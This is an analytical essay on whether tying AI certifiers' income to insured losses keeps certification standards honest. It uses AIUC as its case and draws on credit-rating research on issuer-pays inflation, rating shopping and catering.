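# Does tying AI evaluators' revenue to insured losses keep certification bars honest?

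## The claim and what must be true for it to hold

In AI certification, an outside body (the evaluator, or certifier) tests an AI system or examines the company that built it (the developer), then says whether it meets a written standard. A certificate matters mostly to businesses deciding whether to buy the system, insurers deciding whether to cover it, and end users, the people and firms that rely on it and can be harmed when it fails. Few of them can inspect the system themselves, and the developer usually pays for the inspection.

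Some founders and scholars think insurance can offset that last problem. An insured loss is the part of a harm that an insurance policy pays for. If the evaluator, or whoever hires it, loses money whenever a certified system causes such a loss, the evaluator has its own reason to turn weak systems away. Loss-linked revenue is evaluator income that falls when insured losses on the systems the evaluator certified rise.

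### How the bar can sink under an unchanged standard

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that has raised $40 million (Neely, *AIUC $40m*, 2026), already sells certificates and insurance together. It certifies AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a business such as answering its customers or writing its code. Rune Kvist, its chief executive, explained in Orrick's *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025) that AIUC puts a certificate and an insurance product between an agent company and its customers. The certificate attests that an agent meets a standard called AIUC-1. The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser counts more than 50 controls, or required safeguards, in the standard in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

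Kvist and his co-founder Rajiv Dattani described the evaluation in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a November 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. AIUC keeps a database of things that have gone wrong, such as the Air Canada chatbot that made up a refund policy. For each kind of harm, it lists the safeguards a developer must have, perhaps a filter that catches invented answers or a plan for handling an incident, and checks the code and internal documents for them. AIUC then red-teams the system, attacking it on purpose to see whether the safeguards work. An audit firm, Schellman, collects evidence and writes the report, and AIUC issues the certificate. The certificate lasts a year, with new technical tests every quarter.

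None of this sets the certification bar, which is the level of safety a system must reach in practice to pass, whatever the written standard requires. In the podcast, the host, Nathan Labenz, cited research by Nicholas Carlini and others in which human attackers got past every defence they faced, and Kvist conceded that "with enough effort, every system is breachable". So a pass means the system held up well enough for as long as the evaluator kept attacking it, and the evaluator decides how long that is. Kvist called the stopping point a judgment call that ultimately depends on how much assurance customers will pay for.

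AIUC-1 also doesn't define "AI agent", Zeltser points out, so the developer chooses which agent to submit and which of its tools and data flows the audit covers. Documents alone can satisfy some controls in the standard's safety and society domains. An evaluator that wanted to be lenient could run fewer attacks, agree to a narrower scope, or accept a policy document where it could have run a test, all without changing the text of the standard or the certificate a buyer sees.

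Money is the obvious reason for an evaluator to be lenient, since developers pay AIUC by the year and decide at the end of each year whether to renew. But an evaluator that took no fee might still soften or omit a finding to keep the developer's cooperation. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models, that assessors need this cooperation to see the next model. Changing who pays would not remove this pressure as long as the developer controls access.

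Three payment arrangements recur in the debate. The evaluator's fee can come from the firm under evaluation (developer-pays), the firms that want to use the system (buyer-pays), or the insurer that covers it (insurer-pays).

### The rating agencies

Credit rating agencies worked under the equivalent of developer-pays for decades before 2008. Agencies such as Moody's grade debt by how likely the borrower is to repay, and investors who cannot study every bond rely on the grades. The issuer, the company or bank that sells the debt, pays the agency. Before the crisis, banks packaged home loans into securities, and the agencies gave large parts of them their highest grades. When American homeowners defaulted in large numbers in 2007 and 2008, the agencies cut those grades steeply, and investors who had thought the securities nearly safe took heavy losses. Labenz, who once worked briefly in financial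 services, blamed competition, because an issuer who disliked one agency's grade could take its business to another. Zeltser writes that the issuer-pays model contributed to inflated ratings, meaning ratings better than the agency's evidence supported. Honest error about house prices could have produced many of the same grades, so showing that issuer-pays inflated them requires separate evidence.

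### The claim in its makers' words

Labenz, who disclosed that he is an investor in AIUC, asked its founders how they would avoid ending up like Moody's. Kvist answered that "Moody's does not have financial skin in the game outside of trust". When the crisis came, no direct financial mechanism made the agency pay for the risk it had helped create. He said insurance gives AIUC "the skin in the game to not just lower the standards".

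Dattani explained that AIUC planned to become a managing general agent, a firm that selects and prices risks on behalf of an insurer. The insurer, or carrier, puts up the capital and pays the claims. The carrier would pay AIUC based on its profit from the policies, so that after large losses, in Dattani's words, "we don't get paid, or we get paid much less". Kvist added that carriers would also stop working with a firm whose choices had cost them a lot, which would put AIUC out of business. As of November 2025, this arrangement was still a plan.

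The founders base the argument on a broader view of insurers. Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution that an insurer has reason to avoid requirements that are too onerous, because nobody would buy the policy, and ones that are too lax, because it would pay for the accidents. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist similarly argue that an insurer's profit depends on pricing risk accurately. They cite the fire insurers of eighteenth-century Philadelphia and the insurer-funded laboratory that certifies electrical goods.

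There is a gap in that argument, I think a fairly important one for certificates.

An insurer that prices risk accurately can profit from insuring a dangerous system if the premium is high enough. Kvist told Fortune (2025) that agents which pass the audit could get better insurance terms, much as drivers do for having airbags. But a driver without airbags can still get a policy by paying more. Accurate premiums put pressure on developers, though they do not by themselves determine where an evaluator should set the pass mark.

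Brundage and colleagues offer more guarded support in Appendix G, which covers the risks of letting the audited company pay. They write that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they audit may slide into rubber-stamping, and their example is financial auditing before 2008 rather than credit ratings. The appendix lists several alternatives, including payment by insurers, funding pools administered by a regulator, fees from large business users and an industry-wide levy. They give particular attention to insurers and regulators because both would want an accurate assessment more than a satisfied client. However, the evidence on these alternatives is limited, with few exceptions, and they recommend research rather than a particular model. Dattani and Cristian Trout, a consultant to AIUC, are among the paper's many co-authors, though the paper states that those listed do not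 necessarily agree with every claim.

Appendix G and the AIUC founders propose different arrangements. AIUC charges the developer for the certificate and expects the insurer to provide a second income that shrinks when claims come in. Under Appendix G's insurer-pays arrangement, the evaluator might earn a flat fee that doesn't vary with losses. The insurer bears the loss, and has to notice which evaluator was lenient and stop hiring it. Evidence for one arrangement does not automatically apply to the other.

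### One firm in every role

Zeltser regards AIUC's commercial design as the most consequential question about the certificate. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificate makes available. It also accredits the auditors, which outside bodies do under ISO 42001, an international standard for how companies manage AI. Zeltser reports that Zack Korman, a security researcher, sees conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser thinks the closest precedent is the credit rating agency that is paid by the issuers it rates.

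Dattani said in the podcast that AIUC also helped its smallest customer, which had two or three employees when they began, put the required safeguards in place and fix the problems AIUC's own tests had found. Dattani apparently saw no difficulty in this role. Schellman, by contrast, advertises that it acts only as an assessor, never as a consultant.

According to Zeltser, the founders reply that losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly. "Directly" is a little strong, because the carrier pays the claims. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by the AI security company Mindgard, describes AIUC's exposure as commission and contingent commission on the carrier's policies. AIUC can lose that income, and perhaps the carrier's goodwill, but not the money paid to claimants. Mindgard adds that Korman's objection stands however AIUC structures its insurance arm.

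The founders and their critics agree on the facts but disagree about whether they encourage strict or lenient certification. Kvist said that many of the companies that want a certificate also want insurance. Refusing a certificate may therefore cost AIUC both the evaluation fee and whatever it would have earned on the policy. The insurance business raises the immediate cost of being strict as well as the later cost of having been lenient. Neither the founders nor their critics have given figures to show which cost is larger.

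### Four conditions

For loss-linked revenue to keep the bar honest, four things have to be true:

1. Losses cut the evaluator's income by more than leniency adds to it.
2. Insured losses track the harm to end users.
3. Losses arrive soon enough, and are foreseeable enough, to affect today's decision.
4. Developers cannot turn to an evaluator without such a link.

A little arithmetic shows how the first three depend on each other. Let *G* be what the evaluator gains by passing a weak system, and *H* the harm that system will on average do to its end users. Let *q* be the share of the harm that insurance pays for, *d* the share of those insured losses that the evaluator foresees and expects to answer for, and *s* the share of each dollar of insured loss that comes out of the evaluator's own income. Refusing the certificate pays only if

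*s* × *d* × *q* × *H* > *G*.

Suppose the customer is worth $100,000 a year, which fits the five- to six-figure price range that Kvist called broadly correct. The other numbers are invented. If the evaluator bears 20% of insured losses, insurance pays for half the harm, and the evaluator takes into account half of what insurance pays, then the left side is 5% of *H*. The evaluator gains by passing any system that will do less than $2 million of harm. A larger share can make up for a smaller one, but if any of the three is close to zero, their product is too.

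The left side is also capped, because an evaluator whose stake is its commission can lose only that commission and its future business with the carrier. A $500 million disaster may therefore cost it no more than a $5 million one.

Dattani himself gave some reason to doubt that insured losses track harm. He described a long tail of small AI losses, in the thousands or tens of thousands of dollars for smaller companies, that firms mostly write off and insurers may never see. If nobody claims for these losses, they can't reduce anyone's commission. Labenz allowed that the market may be unable to insure the very largest AI risks, which would leave the government as insurer of last resort.

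AI losses are harder to predict than house fires because there is so little history to go on. Dattani said that an insurance product built on past AI losses would reflect the period before large language models. AIUC uses red teaming instead, and insurers can feed the results into their pricing models. This is sensible, but it means the evaluator relies on its own tests to estimate what leniency will cost. An evaluator that tests lightly finds fewer failures, forecasts fewer claims, and so sees less reason to test harder.

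The last condition is that developers can't get around a strict certifier by going to a more lenient one. Even if AIUC's stake works as Kvist hopes and AIUC turns a weak agent away, the developer can seek a certificate from a firm that has no stake in the claims. If buyers accept that certificate, the agent reaches the same end users. The developer also picks its own auditor within AIUC-1, and Zeltser recalls that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already hurt the credibility of SOC 2, the security attestation that was the model for AIUC-1. The stake Dattani described affects AIUC's pay, but the auditor is a separate firm competing for repeat business.

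## Rating inflation when the rated company pays

An auditor that fails a client risks losing next year's contract, but if it passes a bad one, buyers who lose money may stop trusting its certificates. Rating agencies have faced this choice since they began charging issuers in the 1970s, and economists have modelled it and tried to measure the results.

### From the fee to the grade

Before 2008, the choice was starkest with collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). To make one, a bank pooled loans, bonds or pieces of other securities and sold claims on the pool in slices called tranches. The top tranche was the safest because its investors were paid first, and the bank wanted as much of the pool as possible to be rated AAA, the highest grade. A 2009 draft of Griffin and Tang's *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* describes the rating process. The bank sent its terms to an agency,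 and the two could go back and forth over the assumptions. If they couldn't agree, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract and go to another agency. Banks could also use the agencies' rating software for free, so they often had a good idea of the model's result before they asked for a rating.

Typically, the agency earned its full fee only if the bank accepted the rating. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) counts the resulting temptation to understate risk among the industry's main conflicts of interest. Agencies also relied on repeat business from a few banks. A 2010 version of the paper cites a sample in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that 11 arrangers were behind 92% of CDOs built on subprime mortgages. An agency that annoyed one of them risked losing its fees on future deals as well.

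Most of the leniency probably happens in borderline cases. An agency that gave AAA to obvious junk would have no excuse later, but an analyst can usually defend, without lying, the more lenient of two plausible assumptions about, say, how many borrowers will default at the same time. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) interpret their findings as agencies letting quality slip at the margin without setting out to deceive anyone.

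Concern for its reputation discourages an agency from inflating ratings. Investors who lose money on AAA debt may ignore the agency's next AAA rating, and then issuers have no reason to pay for one. This penalty comes late, if it comes at all. Becker and Milbourn point out that agencies first rate many corporate bonds ten or even twenty years before maturity. A weak bond may avoid default by luck, and if it does default, the agency can blame bad luck.

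### The inequality

Bolton and colleagues model this as a simple game. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one never defaults, and a bad one defaults with probability *p*. The agency sets its fee, *f*, and then receives a private signal about the investment, which is right with probability *e*. It reports "good" or "bad", and the issuer decides whether to buy the report and publish it. No issuer buys a "bad" report. If the investment later defaults and investors learn that the agency reported "good" despite a bad signal, they ignore the agency from then on, and it loses all its future profits, *V*.

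Suppose the signal is bad. An honest report earns no fee and keeps *V* safe. A false one earns *f*, and costs the agency *V* only if the investment really is bad (probability *e*) and then defaults (probability *p*). Inflating the rating therefore pays when

*f* > *e* × *p* × *V*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agency's signal is right 80% of the time, bad investments default 25% of the time, and the agency's future profits are worth $10 million. The expected penalty for inflating a rating is $2 million, which exceeds a $1 million fee, so the agency does better by rating honestly. In a boom, rising house prices let struggling borrowers refinance, and perhaps only 5% of bad investments default. The expected penalty falls to $400,000, and the same agency with the same criteria does better by inflating.

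The fee depends on the mix of investors. In the model, sophisticated investors know the agency's incentives and see through an inflated rating, while trusting investors take every rating at face value. Without a rating, the issuer could sell one unit to every investor at a middling price, *B*. With an inflated rating, it can sell two units at a high price, *A*, but only to the trusting share of investors, *t*. The most it will pay for the rating is the difference, 2*tA* − *B*, so a larger trusting share raises both the fee and the reward for inflating. Bolton and colleagues expect more investors to be trusting in a boom, when checking seems less worthwhile. Booms therefore increase the gain from inflating ratings and reduce the expected penalty.

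A growing market might offset this by giving the agency more future business to protect. Becker and Milbourn note that temporary growth does not, because it makes today's fees large compared with later ones. Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006.

The penalty in the model is harsher than a real one. Bolton and colleagues assume that after a default investors can tell for certain whether the agency lied, an assumption they call "somewhat extreme". If investors recognise a lie with probability *c*, the right-hand side shrinks to *e* × *p* × *c* × *V*. If they recognise one lie in four, the $2 million penalty falls to $500,000, which is less than the $1 million fee, so a false rating is profitable even in ordinary times. For AI certifiers, *c* may be low because every system is breachable, as Kvist remarks, and a lenient evaluator would use that as its defence after a breach.

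Loss-linked revenue has a real advantage here. Suppose a failure also costs the evaluator *L* in lost commission. Inflation then pays only when

*f* > *e* × *p* × (*c* × *V* + *L*).

The evaluator's commission falls when claims come in, whether or not anyone can show that it was lenient, so *L* does not depend on *c*, but it still depends on *p*. An evaluator that expects few failures will worry less about losing either its commission or its reputation, so both restraints weaken in good years.

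In the model, making issuers pay before they see the rating removes the agency's reason to inflate it. An evaluator on an annual contract would still have an incentive to please the client so that the contract is renewed.

### Payment

Moody's began charging issuers in 1970. Its main rival, Standard & Poor's (S&P), kept charging investors until July 1974 and then switched too, which created something close to an experiment. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used Moody's ratings of bonds from 1971 to 1978 as a benchmark for S&P's ratings of the same bonds, before and after S&P's switch.

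S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while it charged investors, but rose to match them after it began charging issuers. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the average increase was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The increase lowered the interest rate on a bond by about a tenth of a percentage point, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

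Comparing Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bond rules out most other explanations. A recession or a change in corporate finances should have affected both agencies' ratings. The SEC gave certain agencies official status in 1975, which might have changed their behaviour, but Moody's and S&P both received it.

After S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers, it raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater, namely on bonds likely to bring in larger fees and on bonds of lower credit quality, whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. This suggests that the switch did not simply correct an old bias from S&P being too strict when investors paid, since a general correction should have raised ratings on the other bonds too.

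Of the studies here, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of who pays, since the agency and its scale stayed the same while the payer changed. But it covers one agency that changed payers once, fifty years ago, and the effect was modest.

### Discretion

Griffin and Tang studied how far a rating agency's judgment moved its grades away from its model's results. They obtained the data that one of the three big agencies had used to rate 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. For each deal, they compared the share of the pool that qualified for AAA under the agency's model with the share that the agency graded AAA.

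The AAA share the agency allowed was only loosely related to the share the model allowed, with a correlation of 0.49. In the 2009 draft, 84% of the adjustments enlarged the AAA share, and the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points. The deals that looked worst in the model got the largest increases. In the fifth of deals with the smallest qualifying share, the model allowed 42.6% of the pool to be AAA and the agency allowed 69.4%. In the top fifth, where the model already allowed about 85%, the agency added almost nothing. As a result, deals of quite different quality had AAA tranches of similar size.

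An analyst can have good reasons to overrule a model, such as an experienced manager or insurance on part of the pool. Griffin and Tang found that such reasons did not explain the adjustments. They also found that deals with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades, a result they confirm in the published version. If the analysts had known something useful that the model left out, the deals they favoured should have held up as well as the rest.

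This is strong evidence that discretion made the ratings worse. It is weaker evidence about why the agency used its discretion that way, because issuers paid for all 916 ratings and there is no investor-paid group for comparison. *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, another study of CDOs, reports that both S&P and Moody's went beyond their models in a way consistent with competitive pressure.

It is troubling for AI certification that the agency drifted this far from its model even though the model was quantitative. AIUC has no equivalent figure for when to stop attacking a system, so an outsider could not measure the same kind of drift.

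### Competition

Becker and Milbourn studied what happened as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share while issuers continued to pay for ratings. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Because its growth varied a lot across industries, they could test whether S&P and Moody's had changed their ratings more where Fitch had grown more.

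The established agencies' ratings seem to have become more generous as Fitch gained market share. When Fitch's share was one standard deviation higher (about 14 percentage points), their ratings were 0.19 steps higher on average, equivalent to roughly one firm in five moving up a step, for example from A− to A. With controls for each firm and its finances, the estimate dropped to about one in nine and was only weakly significant. Ratings also became worse at predicting default. Firms with speculative ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with investment-grade ratings when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

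Becker and Milbourn favor the explanation that competition reduced *V* in the inequality, the future profits that make a reputation worth protecting. Theory does not settle the matter, because in Bolton and colleagues' model a second agency reduces both the fee an agency can charge for an inflated rating and the profits it stands to lose. The clearer harm from competition in that model comes from issuers choosing among ratings.

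Researchers also disagree about the data. Some other difference between industries may have affected both Fitch's growth and ratings. Becker and Milbourn tried to address this by predicting Fitch's later share from its 1995 share alone, since Fitch tended to grow faster where it had started small. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used a different method to control for unobserved industry effects and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings.

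So the effect of competition on rating levels remains in doubt. That dispute does not affect the evidence on the effect of payment, because Jiang and colleagues did not use Fitch's market share.

### Reputation and bad models

Other researchers share Bae and colleagues' view that reputation keeps ratings honest. Covitz and Harrison (2003), whom Becker and Milbourn cite, studied Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002 and found that concern for reputation outweighed any conflict of interest. In *Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley use a model to show how reputation can keep ratings sound even though issuers pay for them and can withhold unflattering ones. They put more of the blame on regulators. A bank or insurer that owns AAA debt can hold less capital against it, so the rating is useful to it even if it doubts the rating's accuracy.

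Many people also misjudged the housing market. In October 2008 S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress that the agency's historical data and assumptions had led it to badly underestimate the severity of the downturn. Griffin and Tang list other possible causes, including fraud and lax standards among mortgage lenders, overconfidence about how much defaults would cluster, and coding errors. An agency paid by investors would have made many of the same mistakes if it had used the same models.

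A bad model can explain why a tranche that it rated AAA failed, but not why the agency then made the tranche bigger. Griffin and Tang also found that only 1.4% of the AAA deals closed before April 2007 met the agency's own stated default standard for AAA, which a bad model can't explain either. Most of the rest met the standard for AA, one category lower. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had kept to its model and its standards, the tranches it rated AAA would have earned BBB on average, the lowest investment-grade category. It seems that the model underestimated the risk and that the agency also gave higher ratings than the model supported.

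The case for reputation as a restraint is stronger for ordinary corporate bonds than for CDOs. S&P's ratings rose by a fifth of a category when it began charging issuers, so something was still restraining it. Corporate borrowers publish accounts and agencies have rated them for generations, whereas CDOs were new and much of the information about them was private. A few banks also brought most of the CDO business. In the inequality, *c* was therefore low for CDOs, and *f* covered future deals as well as the current one.

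AI certificates resemble CDO ratings in their short track record and private evidence, but AI failures may appear sooner. An AI customer service agent that invents refund policies may do so within weeks, while a bad bond can take years to default. Faster failures would make reputation matter more for AI certifiers than for rating agencies, provided that buyers hear about the failures and connect them to the certificate.

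### Who pays AI evaluators in 2026

Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that organisations assessing AI are generally funded by a mixture of philanthropy and payments from frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models. AIUC is at the commercial end of this range. It charges developers annual fees and plans to take a commission on insurance. Most of the specialist organisations that test frontier models are non-profits, and some of them refuse developers' money.

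METR, a non-profit that assesses whether AI systems could escape human control, states on its site that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It names many of its donors and discloses that a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It also turns down donations made by frontier-company employees or at their direction. Its earlier rule was looser. In the forum post *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder wrote that it was open to gifts from individual lab employees, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as those gifts made up less than half of its funding. She also described METR as "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

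One of the incentives she listed remains. METR makes significant use of free tokens, the units in which companies meter and bill the use of their models. These are a subsidy in kind, though no fee depends on the result. METR also needs the companies to take part in some of its work. METR's *Why donate?* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside frontier companies, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participated. Refusing fees removes *f* from the inequality but does not end METR's dependence on the companies.

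Epoch AI, a non-profit that researches trends in AI, is more specific about amounts. Its *Funders* lists each donation of $70,000 or more with the date and donor. In October 2026, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving gave it $22.7 million in general support. Epoch AI describes donors as its primary source of income, so the list doesn't cover all its revenue, but it does show how heavily Epoch AI relies on one donor.

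Governments fund a third group of evaluators. Brundage and colleagues put the UK AI Security Institute's funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100. A publicly funded institute still needs developers to give it access, but it doesn't depend on them for revenue.

Brundage and colleagues found that AI evaluators and developers almost always negotiate their contracts privately and keep them confidential, and that regulators and the public rarely see the terms on scope, access or publication. S&P, by contrast, disclosed in February 2008 that it charged up to 4.25 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the amount issued for most corporate transactions, with a minimum of $67,500. An investor could at least estimate how much a rating earned the agency. To do the same for an AI certificate, a buyer would need to know whether any of the fee depends on a pass and how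 much of the evaluator's income comes from that developer. Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial relationships to be mandatory.

Several legislative proposals would make it more common for AI developers to pay their evaluators. They rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to check developers against set safety outcomes. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire IVOs, but it has not become law. Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a developer in court without fully shielding it from liability. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that developers would typically both choose and pay the IVO under these schemes, so an IVO that wants repeat business has reason to be lenient.

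Supporters reply that the government could revoke a lenient IVO's licence. Weil doubts that it could tell which IVOs were lenient, since governments use IVOs mainly because they lack expertise themselves. The legal benefit of certification also creates a problem similar to the one Cole and Cooley see in bank regulation. Because a certificate helps in court even if no buyer believes it, developers will pay more for a pass, and an evaluator's reputation with buyers will matter less.

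## Rating shopping when the rated company chooses

Certificates can be too favourable on average even if every evaluator reports exactly what it found. A developer can apply to several evaluators and show buyers only the result it likes best, a practice known in finance as rating shopping. Skreta and Veldkamp modelled it in 2009 with rating agencies that never lie. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) summarises their finding that the ratings issuers disclose for complex assets can be too high on average even though each agency's estimate is unbiased.

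### Honest evaluators, biased certificates

Suppose an AI system's true score is 70 and the pass mark is 75. An evaluator's score is the true score plus a random error, normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 5. The system passes only if the error is at least +5, which happens 16% of the time. If the developer applies to three evaluators whose errors are independent, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.84³, or about 40%. With five evaluators it is 58%.

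Shopping also makes the certificate less informative. Suppose the pool has as many good systems, which deserve an 80, as weak ones. A single evaluator passes 84% of the good systems, and a good system that tries five evaluators is almost certain to get a pass. Weak systems hold 16% of the certificates when every developer applies once, and 37% when every developer can try five evaluators.

The effect of shopping depends on how noisy the tests are. With a standard deviation of 2 instead of 5, the weak system passes a single test 0.6% of the time, and five attempts give it only a 3% chance of passing at least once. Ratings for complex assets are easier to shop for because honest agencies disagree about them more. Red teaming is probably noisy too, since the result depends on who attacks the system and for how long. But evaluators that all use the same attacks will make many of the same errors,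 so a fifth opinion adds little to the system's chance of passing.

Shopping misleads buyers because they don't see the failed attempts. If they knew that only one of five evaluators had passed a system, they would have little doubt that it was weak, since that result is about 150 times as likely for the weak system as for the good one. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang make the same point about credit ratings. Shopping does no harm if issuers must disclose every rating they ask for, because investors can then work out the truth.

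### Lowering the bar to win the client

An evaluator that knows its clients can leave may stop grading honestly and lower its pass mark to keep them. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang call this catering. If the evaluator lowers its pass mark from 75 to 72, the weak system's chance of passing rises from 16% to 34%. If three evaluators all do this, the system has a 72% chance of at least one pass.

Disclosure would not stop catering, because evaluators that have all lowered their bars will mostly report passes. Catering still depends on shopping, since an evaluator has no reason to lower its bar unless clients can go elsewhere. Eric Kolchinsky, who ran part of Moody's CDO business, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that in his time there he could refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The banker brought in another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

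Securities with only one rating can help distinguish shopping from catering. If issuers shop and agencies stay honest, a missing second rating suggests another agency viewed the security less favorably, so securities with one rating should perform worse than those with two. If agencies cater, a second rating is weak evidence of quality.

Benmelech and Dlugosz found some evidence of rating shopping. They studied 30,499 securities, mostly backed by home loans, that had been bought by CDOs issued between 2005 and 2007. After they controlled for type and year of issue, securities with one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded by January 2008 than those with more than one. Among AAA securities, the gap was 13.8 points. The result depends on the controls, because the raw downgrade rate was lower for securities with one rating (13%) than for those with two (16%) or three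 (22%). Benmelech and Dlugosz suggest that harder-to-rate securities may have needed more ratings.

They also describe how issuers may have been drawn to S&P because its model for CDOs backed by corporate debt assumed that companies in different industries default independently. This assumption allowed issuers to reach a target rating with less protection for investors. When S&P updated its criteria in December 2005, it put parts of 18 deals on watch for a possible change of rating. Fourteen of the 18 had a rating from S&P alone.

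But only about 6% of the securities in the sample had a single rating, and more than 80% had two or three. Shopping in the strict sense therefore can't explain what went wrong with most of them. Benmelech and Dlugosz note that an issuer negotiating with two agencies could threaten to drop one, which might make both more lenient even if the issuer hired both.

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang studied 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 and found the opposite. Investors seemed to value a second rating, accepting a yield about 0.04 to 0.05 percentage points lower on AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P. On an average deal, even the smaller figure was worth about $1.5 million to the issuer, roughly three times the fee for another rating. Yet deals with only one rating did better, with 0.37 times the odds of an event of default, such as a missed interest payment, compared with deals that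 had both. That estimate controlled for several factors, including the yield investors had demanded.

Benmelech and Dlugosz followed the securities inside CDOs and stopped in January 2008, before many of the worst downgrades, while Griffin, Nickerson and Tang followed the CDOs' own tranches until June 2010. There may well have been shopping in one market and catering in the other. The CDO comparison also depends on the 11% of deals with one rating, and the gap between those and deals with two ratings comes from 2006 and 2007. Before that, deals with two ratings did about as well or slightly better.

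The stronger evidence for catering comes from 716 CDOs for which Griffin, Nickerson and Tang had both Moody's and S&P's assumptions. For the same pools, the two agencies' estimates of how likely the assets were to default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how far defaults would cluster differed by 57%. They still almost always gave AAA ratings to the same tranches.

The agencies reached those ratings by departing from their models. When Moody's model allowed an AAA share 10 percentage points larger than S&P's model did, S&P set its share about 7 points above what its own model allowed. When S&P's model allowed the larger share, Moody's raised its share by about 3.5 points. As in Griffin and Tang's earlier study, larger adjustments predicted worse downgrades. S&P also later cut its ratings by more than Moody's did on the deals whose assets it had originally considered riskier,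 as if returning to its first opinion.

Fear of losing business cannot explain why S&P moved towards Moody's model even when Moody's was the stricter of the two. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang suggest that banks often designed deals around Moody's model, so S&P's ratings would have followed it whether it was stricter or more lenient.

### S&P after it lost its business

Baghai and Becker (2020), in *Reputations and credit ratings*, studied a rating agency that suddenly had to win back clients in the market for commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS). These securities are claims on pools of loans for offices, shops and other commercial property. The details and figures below come from a 2016 draft, *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market*.

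In July 2011, after questions from investors, S&P discovered that it had been using conflicting methods to calculate a key measure in "fusion" deals, which are commercial mortgage-backed securities that combine large and small loans. It withdrew its preliminary ratings from a $1.5 billion Goldman Sachs deal that was about to close, which delayed the deal for weeks and angered issuers and investors. For more than a year, nobody hired S&P to rate a fusion deal. In September 2012 it published new criteria, which some in the market considered lenient, and within weeks JP Morgan hired it, along with three other agencies.

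From January 2008 until the mistake, S&P never disagreed with Moody's or Fitch about any fusion tranche they rated together. After S&P returned, its ratings were on average about a tenth of a step higher than theirs, or between a fifth and a quarter of a step once Baghai and Becker excluded the tranches that every agency rated AAA. The difference appeared in large deals and deals from major issuers, where S&P had most to gain, but not in other kinds of CMBS, where it had kept its business.

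S&P recovered part of its market share. Baghai and Becker do not attribute this entirely to the higher ratings, since S&P may also have changed its prices. S&P later paid about $58 million to settle SEC charges, some of which concerned the 2012 criteria, and accepted a one-year ban from rating fusion deals.

The effect on ratings was small, and some of it may be shopping rather than catering. CMBS issuers get private feedback from several agencies before deciding which to hire, so S&P's published ratings would tend to come from deals where it was relatively generous. *Empirical Analysis of Credit Ratings Inflation as a Game of Incomplete Information* (Chu, 2013) treats the hiring process as an auction in which an agency's bid is its standard for AAA. In this auction, published ratings are biased both because issuers pick the most generous bid and because agencies adjust their bids to get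 picked. Still, S&P rewrote its criteria, and its ratings changed only in the market it had lost.

After clients punished S&P severely for a mistake, it won back business with more lenient ratings. This counts against the idea that reputation alone will discipline evaluators.

### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

A developer can also shop with a single evaluator by submitting several versions of its product and publishing the best score. If the versions are equally good, the arithmetic for five versions is the same as for five evaluators testing one system.

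Something like rating shopping happened at Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for AI models. Visitors ask a question and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and these votes determine each model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from about 2 million of these contests and found that a few developers had privately tested many versions of their models. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to the release of Llama 4. Developers did not have to publish every result, and in the paper's simulation, choosing the best of several versions could add about 100 points to a score.

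Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

Arena, the operator, replied that the 100 points came from an amount of random variation the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes came in. It denied favouring large companies and said any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed. Cohere itself had tested nine since January 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI.

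The leaderboard operator makes a good argument that fresh votes gradually remove luck from the scores. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes versions that win because they are better from versions that win by luck. Finding the better version is part of a leaderboard's purpose. In the worked example, a weak system that eventually gets a pass from one of five evaluators still has only a 16% chance of passing a new test.

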